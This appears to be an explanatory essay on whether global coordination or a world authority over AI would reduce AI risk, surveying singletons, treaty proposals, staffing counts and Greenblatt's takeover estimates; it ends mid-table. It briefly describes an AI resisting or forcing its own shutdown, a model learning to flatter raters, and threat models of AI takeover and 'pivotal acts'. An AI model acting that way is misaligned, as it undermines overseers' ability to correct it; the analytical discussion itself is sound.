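# Global coordination and a world authority as ways to reduce AI risk

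## What a world authority over AI would be

Global coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) means any arrangement in which the main states and developers jointly restrain themselves, with or without a central body to enforce it. A world authority over AI would be a human institution with power over AI development in every country, though it need not govern anything else. No such institution exists. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on global AI governance, describes an order shaped by many actors who have different kinds of power and no common plan. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists among the unsolved problems how states could overcome their geopolitical and ideological divisions and build a lasting, authoritative regime.

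People want such a regime largely because they fear where AI is heading. AI safety, the field that studies this danger, has mostly approached it from the engineering side. Technical safety work is research on how to build, train and test AI systems so that they do what people intend. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making a system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users want. Alignment is hard because nobody writes the behaviour of a modern AI system line by line. Developers start with a very large set of adjustable numbers and have computers change them repeatedly until the system's outputs score well on examples or on people's ratings. A system can score well for the wrong reason; for example, one that learns from human approval may learn to flatter people.

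The main worry is superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. A lesser worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match people across such work and which most writers expect to come first. People can correct or switch off a weak system that misbehaves, but they might not be able to do so with one that can outthink them. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay of June 2026, describes superintelligent systems as agents with their own objectives, unlike earlier weapons, which were tools in human hands. It also argues that research on controlling AI is falling behind the growth in AI's abilities. OpenAI, which is itself working towards superintelligence, warns in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly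 beyond human understanding.

Developers work on these problems in an AI race, a competition in which each developer gains by being first and loses ground by spending effort on safety. OpenAI cites itself as an example. In September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep to comparable standards. A company's account of its own sacrifices deserves some skepticism, but the incentive to put speed ahead of safety exists whether or not OpenAI is sincere.

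Nearly every proposal also refers to training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Regulators care about training compute because a very large training run needs many specialised chips, a building to house them and a lot of electricity, all of which outsiders can look for. For this reason, many plans for verification, or checking that the parties to an agreement keep it, start with compute.

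### The complaint about technical safety work

The debate over a world authority starts with the complaint that safety researchers study how to code and train AI systems but say little about institutions that could govern all of them. Casper (2025) makes a similar complaint to his colleagues in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*. He argues that alignment would be enough for safety only if AI's combined effects on society caused no catastrophe and the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible, and he doubts both. He compares AI to nuclear technology. It does what its users want, whether they want electricity or a destroyed city, but the danger of nuclear war persists for reasons unrelated to engineering.

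Readers of the essay disputed its description of the field. One replied that practically every technical alignment researcher talks about governance and competitive pressure "all the time these days", and pointed to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established safety organisation that had left technical alignment for governance. The objection has some support. MIRI's governance team later drafted a treaty, set out in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of technical methods, has a section on governance and calls it necessary alongside technical solutions. Casper answered that he was judging what people in the field do, and that large parts of it act as if alignment were sufficient. His complaint is then about how the field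 divides its work, which cannot be settled by quoting what researchers say.

Casper asks for more capable governments, more transparency and accountability, and better preparation for disasters. He thinks it unlikely that any one coalition will come to monopolise AI. A country could do everything he asks for on its own, so the complaint does not lead directly to a world authority.

### Local and global solutions

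One argument for institutions that cover the whole world is that, if AI is dangerous by default, knowing how to make a safe one does not prevent somebody, somewhere, from making an unsafe one. *The second system problem*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger dynomight, illustrates this with a story in which a careful person solves the very difficult problem of building a harmless AI. A neighbour sees how useful it is, builds another one sloppily, and everyone dies.

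*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) divides solutions into two kinds. A local solution affects only one AI. Examples are alignment and "boxing", which means giving a system little access to the outside world. A global solution affects every AI that anyone on Earth might build. Turchin and colleagues judged that most proposals up to then were local. A local solution can become global only if it spreads to all other systems, and they name two ways this could happen. Countries could adopt it through an international agreement, or the first AI built on it could gain sole power over the world.

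They sort the global solutions by how many advanced AI systems would exist at the end, and arrive at four groups.

"No AI" solutions ban AGI or otherwise prevent its use. The means include treaties and control of scarce inputs such as chip factories, of which there were around 200 when they wrote. The most extreme option they consider is nuclear attacks on research centres, which they dismiss as impractical and morally unacceptable. They reject all "No AI" solutions because giving up AI would forfeit its benefits and because they think the pressure to build it is too strong for a ban to hold.

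"One AI" solutions use the first dominant system to stop anyone from making a rival. A well-known version is AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat above human intelligence, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, which would keep things under control while people worked out how to go further safely. Turchin and colleagues note that creating it may require a united world government. They also report the objection that making the Nanny safe would mean solving almost all of the alignment problem first. If one country instead built an AI to suppress everyone else's, other states could treat that as an act of war and might launch a nuclear strike before the machine was finished.

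A "net of AIs" would be many systems that watch one another and together overpower any that becomes dangerous, somewhat as an immune system attacks a cancerous cell. In "humans inside AI" schemes, people would become part of the system, through brain implants or as "uploads" (copies of human minds that run on computers), so there would be no separate machine to align. Uploading is far off, if it is possible at all.

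Their recommendations are rather modest. They saw no prospect of the coordination that a Nanny would need, so they favoured products that might spread by themselves, such as safety tools that firms would sell as a service, like antivirus software. They thought several of these products could later form the basis of an AI police. The catalogue mixes near-term ideas with very remote ones, and few later writers on governance would recognise all of it as their subject. Its underlying distinction is sound, though, and any safety proposal can fairly be tested by asking what would make it apply to a developer who does not want it.

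### Singletons

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton", the set-theory term for a set with only one member, to describe a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers would include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It could also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition depends on the domain, so a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

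Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine strong enough that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Another is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code tells its followers to favor one another. Once enough people follow it and can tell who else does, an outsider does better by joining. The code may then spread until everyone follows it. If its rules are enough to coordinate conduct worldwide, it amounts to a singleton even without a ruler or capital city.

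World government is therefore only one kind of singleton among many. Bostrom defines a singleton by its ability to solve global coordination problems and leaves its form open. A machine singleton might be so unobtrusive that people hardly noticed it in daily life, and a republic could allow enormous variety within it. A weak world government would not be a singleton. Bostrom names the League of Nations and the United Nations as the most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government, and neither could stop a great power from defying it. He thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, because an agency able to end arms races could also ruin a whole civilisation at once. He also offers the opinion that one is more likely than not to form eventually.

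A world authority over AI might fall well short of all this, with no need to levy taxes or draw borders. A reader commenting on Stuart Armstrong's *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of world government, wondered about a "non-sovereign" singleton that dealt only with threats to human survival. The reader offered the medieval Catholic Church as a partial precedent, since it collected about a tenth of peasants' income across Europe while the states they lived in fought each other. But the reader was unsure whether such a body could stop countries at war from running dangerous research programmes, which is also the hard case for AI.

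### Four degrees of authority

Many bodies could exist between today's patchwork and a singleton. Four levels of authority cover this range: agreed rules, an agency that inspects, one joint project with all rivals banned, and a full singleton.

The standards that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 are an example of agreed rules. They would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and no developer could pass a given threshold of capability without first demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The company suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as part of the measure. On their own, such rules depend on each developer applying them honestly to its own models. The stricter rules in the MIRI draft require more than developers' honesty. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to cap the scale of training and prohibit dangerous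 research, and they make verification a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other.

The usual model for an inspecting agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose staff work inside facilities that handle nuclear material. But Accascina (2026) observes in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work. British and American government institutes do test leading models, under voluntary agreements with the companies. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world may need something like an IAEA for AI, and also warned that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin".

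Turchin and colleagues doubt that an AI agency could limit itself to inspection. When the IAEA fails, a coalition of states can resort to sanctions or military force. An AI agency, they argue, would need much tighter and faster control and the right to use force itself, which would make it in effect a world government built to contain AI. This argument does not hold in every case, since one body can inspect while others punish, as happens with nuclear material. It is more persuasive when there is less time to reverse a violation after discovering it.

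In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy and colleagues (2023) propose a joint project with all rivals banned. Their consortium would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train models above a certain threshold of compute. Member states would make such training illegal everywhere else and require cloud-computing providers, which rent out the machines that most AI companies use, to block any run above the limit. *Taking control* (2023) argues that, with a global cap on everybody else's compute, the consortium could study how to control powerful AI without racing anyone. Milder proposals for joint research have no such ban. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), for example, considers an international safety project that would speed up technical work but would first have to overcome difficulties in getting access to the models.

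A full singleton could be a world republic founded on purpose, or it could arise without anyone planning it. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its publisher, Forethought, describes as closer to work in progress, explains how the unplanned kind could happen. The first project to build AGI decides what the system will obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board has a technological lead large enough to disarm other states or stop them from building superintelligence themselves, and it can decide what happens to the world. Forethought says this depends on how fast, lasting and concentrated the advance is. It considers a private company least likely to gain this power, because a government can seize a company. A consortium of governments has more force behind it and might contain the entire supply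 chain for chips, which leaves fewer outsiders able to restrain it. On this account, a body like MAGIC could become a singleton more easily than a single firm could.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways a global government could form. A country or coalition could outgrow the rest of the world combined, or the major powers could agree to create a global government. Either way, the government's constitution might last for an extremely long time. Writers on the subject call this lock-in, meaning a state of the world, such as a permanent dictatorship, that nobody can reverse.

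A world authority could lower the risk by reducing the number of AI projects, and so the number of places where somebody might make a fatal mistake. It could reduce haste by removing the reward for finishing first. It could also buy time for alignment research, which helps only if people use the time that way. Under common standards, careful developers would no longer lose ground to careless ones, and enforcement would extend those standards to reckless developers who refuse them.

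Agreed rules might be enough to set common standards and, as long as everyone kept them, to slow the race somewhat. Stopping a developer who refuses to comply requires monitoring and enforcement, and reducing the number of projects to one requires a ban. The dangers also change as the authority gains power. Armstrong expects that a world government would improve the outlook for most of the largest risks, except a stable tyranny with mass surveillance, which he counts as a catastrophe in its own right. That risk matters little for a shared testing standard but a great deal for a body that can coerce every state on Earth, so whether a world authority would make AI safer may well depend on how powerful it is.

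## Counts of safety work and expert estimates of what coordination would achieve

People who say AI safety neglects institutions may mean that fewer people work on institutions than on the AI systems themselves. They may also mean that institutions get less work than they deserve, which a headcount can't settle. A narrower complaint is that the people who do study governance may spend their time on national laws and company rules and ignore world-level bodies.

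### Headcounts

The most recent count of people working in organisations devoted to AI safety dates from September 2025. These organisations had about 600 full-time-equivalent staff doing technical work and about 500 doing non-technical work, mostly policy research, governance and advocacy. The same compiler estimated 300 and 100 for 2022, so the ratio of technical to non-technical staff fell from three to one to about six to five.

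The figures are rough. The compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated intuitively how many of their staff worked on safety after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The 2025 list is more inclusive than the old one, so some of the apparent growth comes from counting more organisations. The compiler also calculated that technical staff had grown by 21% a year, but this assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened.

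Readers who knew the organisations soon found mistakes. Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at 18 rather than the listed 10. The list gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 non-technical staff, but someone there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. Others pointed out that the list misses academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, as well as many Chinese groups.

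How the list counts staff at the large AI companies matters more. It gives OpenAI 15 technical safety staff and 10 in governance. The columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four leading companies, around 200 of them at OpenAI. The two counts must define safety work very differently. Using Olson's figure for OpenAI alone would add about 175 people to a field of 1,100, and if most of them are engineers, technical staff outnumber governance staff by more than the list suggests. Her 373 people were only 3.4% of the four companies' staff.

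The largest entry in the non-technical total is the European AI Office, with 50 people. Together with the British and American government institutes, it accounts for about a sixth of the total. Applying a European law to companies is institutional work, but it is a different job from working out what institutions the world needs, which critics say is missing. Not everyone in the non-technical half of the field tries to influence governments, either. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

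The evidence on money and papers is much weaker. One person who replied to Casper's essay *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* guessed that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, spends about as much on governance and outreach as on technical alignment, but admitted to not knowing the ratio. Another reader, who had read descriptions of the main research organisations, had the impression that 90% of their articles proposed ways to align a single AI and almost none discussed government policy. Neither estimate was based on a count. Fewer staff probably do work on institutions than technical work, though the margin is modest and depends on who counts as a safety worker.

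### How the balance moved

The field began as an attempt to build a safe advanced AI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence for this purpose in 2000. The institute later stopped trying to hasten such a system and turned to the dangers it would pose. It renamed itself MIRI in 2012.

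Much of the theory from this period concerned the goals one should give to a perfectly rational machine. Burden et al. describe a typical result about an AI with an off switch. If the AI values being switched off too little, it will resist, and if it values this too highly, it will try to make people press the switch. If its designers make it indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the outcome is less than excellent. This difficulty lies entirely in the machine's design, so a world government would face it just as a small company would.

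In 2015, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed proposed responses to the risk from AGI and divided them into proposals for society, external constraints on an AI's behaviour, and AIs made safe by their internal design. Social measures were therefore a recognised part of the field, although a survey of proposals is not a count of the people working on each. Four years later, Turchin and colleagues still judged that most proposals would affect only one AI.

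MIRI's move from alignment to governance shows how far the balance has shifted since. The 2025 headcount lists it among the technical organisations with ten staff until 2024, and among the advocacy organisations with five from that year on. MIRI is small, but for many years it was one of the few places that worked on alignment. The newer institutions are larger. Of the government bodies in the headcount, the British and American institutes opened in 2023 and the European AI Office in 2024, so a good part of the non-technical growth came from states rather than from researchers changing their minds.

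### Whether institutions deserve more

AI safety is a small field but may still be large enough for its task. Critics often compare it with climate policy. More than 3,900 non-governmental organisations can attend the United Nations climate negotiations as observers, while AI safety has about 45 non-technical organisations. The comparison is loose because the climate figure covers organisations of every kind, including industry groups. The compiler of the headcount replied to a similar comparison that the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and discovering the law of gravitation took one. How much the next person would achieve on either side matters more than the headcount, and it depends on where the danger comes from.

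In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, Casper considers a future catastrophe caused by AI. Judging by the history of wars and engineering disasters, he thinks the people who triggered it are very unlikely to have been following what everyone then considered the best safety practices. If he is right, better practices would prevent few catastrophes, and most of the benefit would come from making reckless or malicious people follow the existing ones. He adds that progress in alignment has drawbacks, because it can speed up AI development and give people who want to misuse AI a more obedient tool.

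He also attributes the field's priorities to its members' training and the large AI companies' interests. Most members are technical people trained to solve well-defined technical problems, and the companies benefit when the public sees the danger as a technical problem that they are best placed to fix. This may well be true, but it only concerns motives, and alignment could still be the most important problem in the world even if OpenAI benefits from saying so.

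The best reply came from a technical alignment researcher who agreed with much of the premise. The researcher wrote that people might well ignore good safety practices, but they cannot follow practices that nobody has invented. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses similarly need some people to make high-containment equipment cheaper and easier to use, others to press laboratories to use it, and others to argue that certain experiments should not happen at all. None of them makes the others' work pointless. On this view, Casper was wrong to write as if technical and institutional work compete.

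Casper answered that he does not oppose alignment research and was mainly addressing the leading companies and their allies, who he thinks give it more attention than its usefulness justifies. But he also said that people are more likely than not already good enough at alignment for safety, and the disagreement depends on whether he is right about that. If present methods will keep working as AI becomes more capable, additional researchers would do more good in institutions. If they will fail on systems much more capable than people, as his critic expects, then even perfect enforcement would only ensure that everybody uses methods that do not work. The question matters because the two sides compete for people and money.

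Another reader thought Casper had the order of events wrong. This reader argued that smarter agents could solve most coordination failures, so today's institutional difficulties will largely disappear once people can control or align very capable AI. The challenge would then last a few decades and have a large technical component. Casper replied that this reasoning can easily justify harmful actions. The argument also assumes that people get through those decades safely, and that whoever controls the capable AI wants to use it to help everyone cooperate.

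### Political will as the bottleneck

The head of an AI policy think tank made a more practical case for institutional work in a mid-2026 essay, arguing that companies do not apply many easy safety measures the field already knows of, and that a lack of political will, rather than a shortage of research, holds safety back. The essay quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a technical safety organisation, who says he could now list about 40 measures, "none of which seem that hard", that would probably remove much of the problem. Shlegeris has also lowered his estimate of how many of these measures AI companies have the time or appetite to carry out.

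Part of the evidence comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how well AI companies manage risk. The highest score, Anthropic's, was 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found at any of its competitors would score 59%. The essay rightly uses the difference to show how much companies could improve without any new research. That company would still fall 41 percentage points short of a full score. Some of the missing measures may be well known but unused, so the rating doesn't show how much of the shortfall needs research.

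The author also draws on two years of meetings with officials, and estimates that at least a third of the policymakers encountered at international forums had never had a serious conversation about the most extreme risks. In the United States, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023, but the author counted only about three with the kind of understanding that leads to legislation. The essay therefore proposes shifting the American ratio from 3.6 researchers per advocate to one per advocate, or even to three advocates per researcher. The author acknowledges an interest in the outcome, because the author's think tank does this kind of work.

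One reader doubted that current best practices would be enough, or even provide most of the benefit. Another recalled Shlegeris clarifying that his list was for AI of roughly human ability, which would exclude superintelligence, but was unsure of the details and asked him to confirm. The author conceded that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but replied that measures such as testing models and reporting incidents would also show when current methods begin to fail. The author also considered it premature to debate the limits of best practice while companies are so far from reaching them.

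That is a good argument for incident reports and tests, but a weaker one for moving most governance researchers into advocacy. Lobbyists need something specific to ask for, and an international agreement on AI would require many details that no government has yet settled. The essay lists research that would help, including work on turning broad demands into requirements for companies and demonstrations that convince officials of the danger. It also reports the objection that early regulation could lock in bad rules, and responds that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, inaction is far more dangerous than a flawed law. Someone who puts that chance at 1% could accept everything else in the essay and still reject its conclusion.

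Many AI safety leaders seem to share the essay's priorities. In a survey at a summit on existential security in February 2026, they named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities. People who have chosen this work are not neutral judges of its importance, but their answers suggest that the field's leaders do not see safety as mainly an engineering problem.

### World-level work within governance research

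The headcount provides little evidence on whether researchers neglect a world authority in particular, because its categories for non-technical organisations, such as research, governance, advocacy and forecasting, don't include one for international institutions. Two of the organisations have "international" in their names and together employ four people. That figure understates the effort, because groups with broader names also work on international institutions, as MIRI's treaty shows.

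*Advanced AI governance*, a long literature review, sorts work into studies that clarify the problem, studies that identify who could act and by what means, and concrete proposals. The proposals include new multilateral agreements and international institutions, alongside licensing, pauses in development, safety practices inside companies, and domestic regulators. World-level bodies are therefore a recognised topic, but one among many. The review found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting proposals. It estimates that it captures at best about 70% of the research on many of its questions. Much of the rest is unpublished, so a topic with few publications may still have had some attention in private.

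International politics offers better evidence of neglect. The United Nations received 1,534 submissions to its Global Dialogue on AI governance. A text search found that about 7% raised something like a loss of control over AI, and fewer than 1% discussed it as a threat to humanity's survival. More than 200 called for "red lines", meaning things that no AI developer should be allowed to do. The search matched exact phrases, so it would have missed submissions that made the same points in other words. The political-will essay adds that, to its author's knowledge, fewer than five of the core AI safety organisations spend part of their time on the UN outside this consultation.

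Scholars have written about world-level institutions, and hundreds of organisations want some kind of common limit, but judging by these figures, few people seem to be connecting the extreme risks with the international bodies that would have to deal with them.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has estimated the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, under several plans that differ in their level of effort. He was the second most accurate of 413 people who forecast AI progress for 2025, according to the blogger thezvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Plan D is close to today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each AI company are trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown in AI development. Greenblatt first estimated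 the risk of takeover at about 45% under Plan D and about 7% under Plan A.

The AI Futures Project uses the same letters in *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from July 2026 on which Greenblatt also worked. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and in it the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In thezvi's summary of the alternatives, the United States would sabotage rival projects to gain time under Plan B, and the leading developer would use its lead over competitors to work on safety under Plan C. Plan D is a race to superintelligence, and Plan S would shut down development. The AI Futures Project has some sympathy for Plan S but expects that a shutdown agreement would be unstable and hard to get governments to accept.

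Greenblatt's percentages are tentative personal judgements that combine his views on how hard alignment is, how AI companies would behave and what people would do with more time. He expects part of the benefit to come directly from greater care and part from having time to apply technical safety work, so his figures do not support the idea that coordination could replace that work.

His later estimate is less favourable. Using the somewhat different definitions of *AI 2040*, he puts the risk at about 19% under Plan A and 45% under Plan D. The agreement would then reduce the risk by 26 percentage points, or about 58%, whereas his earlier estimate implied 38 points, or about 84%. He stresses that much depends on how well governments carry out the plan and how strong and focused their commitment is. A nearly ideal version would have roughly half the 19% risk, which is close to his first figure.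 Most international agreements are not nearly ideal, so 19% is the more useful number for deciding whether to work towards one.

Even this number is of little use without an estimate of how likely Plan A is. Greenblatt writes that it "isn't likely to happen", though he thinks pushing for something like it is worthwhile. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world will follow either Plan A or Plan D, and that a large campaign could raise the chance of Plan A from 5% to 10%. On his later figures, 45% risk under Plan D and 19% under Plan A, overall risk would fall by 1.3 percentage points, which is 5% of the 26-point gap. On his earlier figures, it would fall by 1.9 points. Either reduction would be an enormous benefit if the danger is as great as he believes, but it would be far smaller than the full gap between the plans.

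Another problem is that the gap between Greenblatt's figures reflects more than the effect of an agreement. A world in which the United States and China sign and enforce a demanding treaty probably also has leaders who understand the danger and companies that take it seriously. Those leaders might have reduced the risk considerably without a treaty. The political-will essay makes a related point, that the quality of an agreement depends largely on the depth of the will behind it.

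Other informed people would give quite different estimates. Nate Soares of MIRI considers the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but he doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects that people who work on alignment with the help of AIs will probably settle on wrong answers and continue anyway. He thinks Plan A is valuable mainly because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he does not believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Presumably, Soares would put the risk under Plan A well above 19%, and Lee would put the risk under Plan D well below 45%. Either change would reduce the estimated benefit of the agreement.

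Greenblatt's forecasting record does not settle this disagreement. Forecasters can find out within a year whether their predictions about AI's abilities were right, but there has never been an AI takeover or a treaty of this kind to check his percentages against. His estimates do show that a technical expert who takes the danger seriously can expect coordination to cut it by more than half and still leave a risk of nearly one in five. Such estimates are also unstable, since his figure for Plan A rose from 7% to 19% when he changed his definitions and reconsidered.

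The figures also cover only the risk of AI takeover. A permanent human tyranny would not count as one, so a world authority could lower Greenblatt's number while making the future worse in other ways. Plan A does not involve such an authority. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could verify what the others were doing, without a single global regulator. Greenblatt's 19% is an estimate for states that restrain and monitor one another, and it is not evidence that a body with power over all of them would do better.

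## The argument that technical work needs a world authority

Greenblatt estimated how much coordination might reduce the risk from AI. Why safe engineering should need any help from politics is a separate matter, and the usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A safe AI design protects people only from the systems that use it.
2. Some developer will build a powerful AI without it.
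3. One unsafe system may be enough to cause a global catastrophe.
4. Therefore safe designs can't protect the world on their own, and something must also restrain the developers who don't use them.

A world authority could provide the restraint, but so could a treaty, a group of allied countries or better defences against rogue AI. How much power the restraint needs depends on how well supported the premises are.

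### Testing the premises

Existing AI systems give some support to the claim that a safe design protects people only from the systems that use it. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Nielsen thinks safeguards are unstable in general, because "Understand the world as deeply as possible" is a clear goal for a developer, while people have to keep renegotiating what a safe system may reveal. Anyone who can copy a safe system can therefore train away its safeguards and keep its abilities.

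Technical work includes more than designs, though. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) also counts published research, shared tests for dangerous abilities, and "hardening" the world against attack by rogue AIs. A hospital that fixes a flaw in its computers is safer from every AI that might exploit the flaw, whoever built the AI. So the premise is roughly true of alignment but false of technical safety work as a whole.

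The chance that some developer will go without the safe design depends mainly on how many developers can build a very powerful AI. Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if many people each have some independent chance of taking an action, somebody will almost certainly take it. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of ignoring the safe design. The chance that at least one ignores it is 27% with three developers and 88% with twenty. The premise that some developer will ignore it is therefore much less certain while only a few companies can afford the largest training runs than it would be if the cost fell sharply.

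Nielsen expects that armed forces and many open-source groups will refuse on principle to accept limits on what their systems may find out. Carlsmith's later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, adds developers who don't believe in the danger and would rush ahead whatever anyone else did. He is more hopeful about those who do believe in it. A developer who expects its rivals to hold back may do best by holding back too, because a catastrophe would also kill its own people.

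The claim that one failure may be enough is the hardest to judge. It would be true if attack were much easier than defence, as it might be with an engineered virus, and false if other AI systems and ordinary institutions could contain the damage. People have mostly allowed innovation and dealt with problems as they arose, and Nielsen concedes that for every failure like asbestos or leaded petrol there are thousands of cases where institutions largely coped. But he argues that coping takes time, and a sudden advance may not leave any. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. His mistake shows that experts can miss a leap of this size, but it is not evidence that AI will make one.

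Carlsmith warns against planning only for the worst case. He imagines a breakthrough that lets anybody turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence that could easily take over the world. Someone who insisted on safety even then would probably end up favouring highly coercive, centralised global governance, despite its other drawbacks. If dangerous AI instead needs a huge data centre, an authority would only have to control a few companies and the states that host them.

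### Whether the first safe AI could protect everyone

One reply is that technical work should still come first even if all three premises are true. If the first very powerful AI were safe, its makers could use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Some writers call this a "pivotal act", a single use of AI that drastically improves the world's safety. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as saying he would accept an AGI that could perform one if its chance of killing over a billion people were below 50%. Carlsmith objects to the idea for several reasons, including that it often relies on the assumption that doom is otherwise the default.

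Turchin and colleagues suggest that the first AI might gain its position without fighting anyone, through commercial success or by negotiating so well that everyone wanted its services. But they think the main problem with using the first AI to take over the world is that the prospect encourages people to militarise AI. Rivals would also have more reason to hurry if they expected the winner to rule them.

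The plan also depends on a careful developer finishing first. Turchin and colleagues find some encouragement in nuclear history. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, checked whether an explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Later programmes seem to have been less cautious. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops, and an Indian team dropped explosives intended for its first bomb while assembling it. These are only a few anecdotes, and the Americans made serious mistakes too. Bostrom recounts that before their Castle Bravo test in 1954, they calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with an upper limit of 8. The bomb yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had assumed would be inert contributed to the reaction.

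Even if everything went well, a machine that could stop all rivals would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. The reply therefore still involves a world authority, but the authority would come after the technical problem is solved, and whoever solved it would choose the ruler.

### Coordination problems that a singleton would solve

Bostrom's case for a singleton covers more than AI. In his 2005 essay, he lists problems that may be impossible to solve while the world has many independent powers at the top level.

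Arms races are the most familiar example. They can end in enormous destruction or even extinction, and they are expensive even without a war. Another example is a race to colonise space. According to Bostrom, a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts that, unless there is a singleton, competing colonists will use up the resources of the cosmos in their hurry to get ahead.

Bostrom also worries about extreme inequality. A state, a small elite or one person might gain a decisive advantage, for example by building superintelligence, and use it to harm everybody else or seize vast resources. He admits that the winner might then form a singleton of its own, but argues that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

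The remaining problem is evolution. Over a long enough period, competition might favour kinds of beings and ways of life that nobody would want, since evolutionary pressure is not guaranteed to produce good outcomes. A singleton could deliberately change which traits succeed.

Arms races and extreme inequality are the problems that matter most for AI safety. Bostrom claims the advantage of avoiding them only for a good singleton. Even with the arms race over, the singleton's engineers would still have to find out how to make the AI safe.

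### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom's 2019 paper gives a more detailed argument for strong institutions. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes this to luck rather than careful policy, and notes that people cannot uninvent a technology.

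His main illustration is "easy nukes". Building an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines that it required only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could try to ban nuclear physics, but students would guess why, and scientists abroad would rediscover the secret. They could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Hundreds of individuals would probably each destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

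The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will eventually give people abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He says the world is in this condition now and describes three features of it. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone strongly opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely, with many acting from self-interest and a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

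He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
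|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people bring it about | Easy nukes | Preventive policing in every state, and global governance where a state refuses to provide it |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike to which the victim can't respond | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Regulation in every state, and global governance to stop some from leaving the effort to others |
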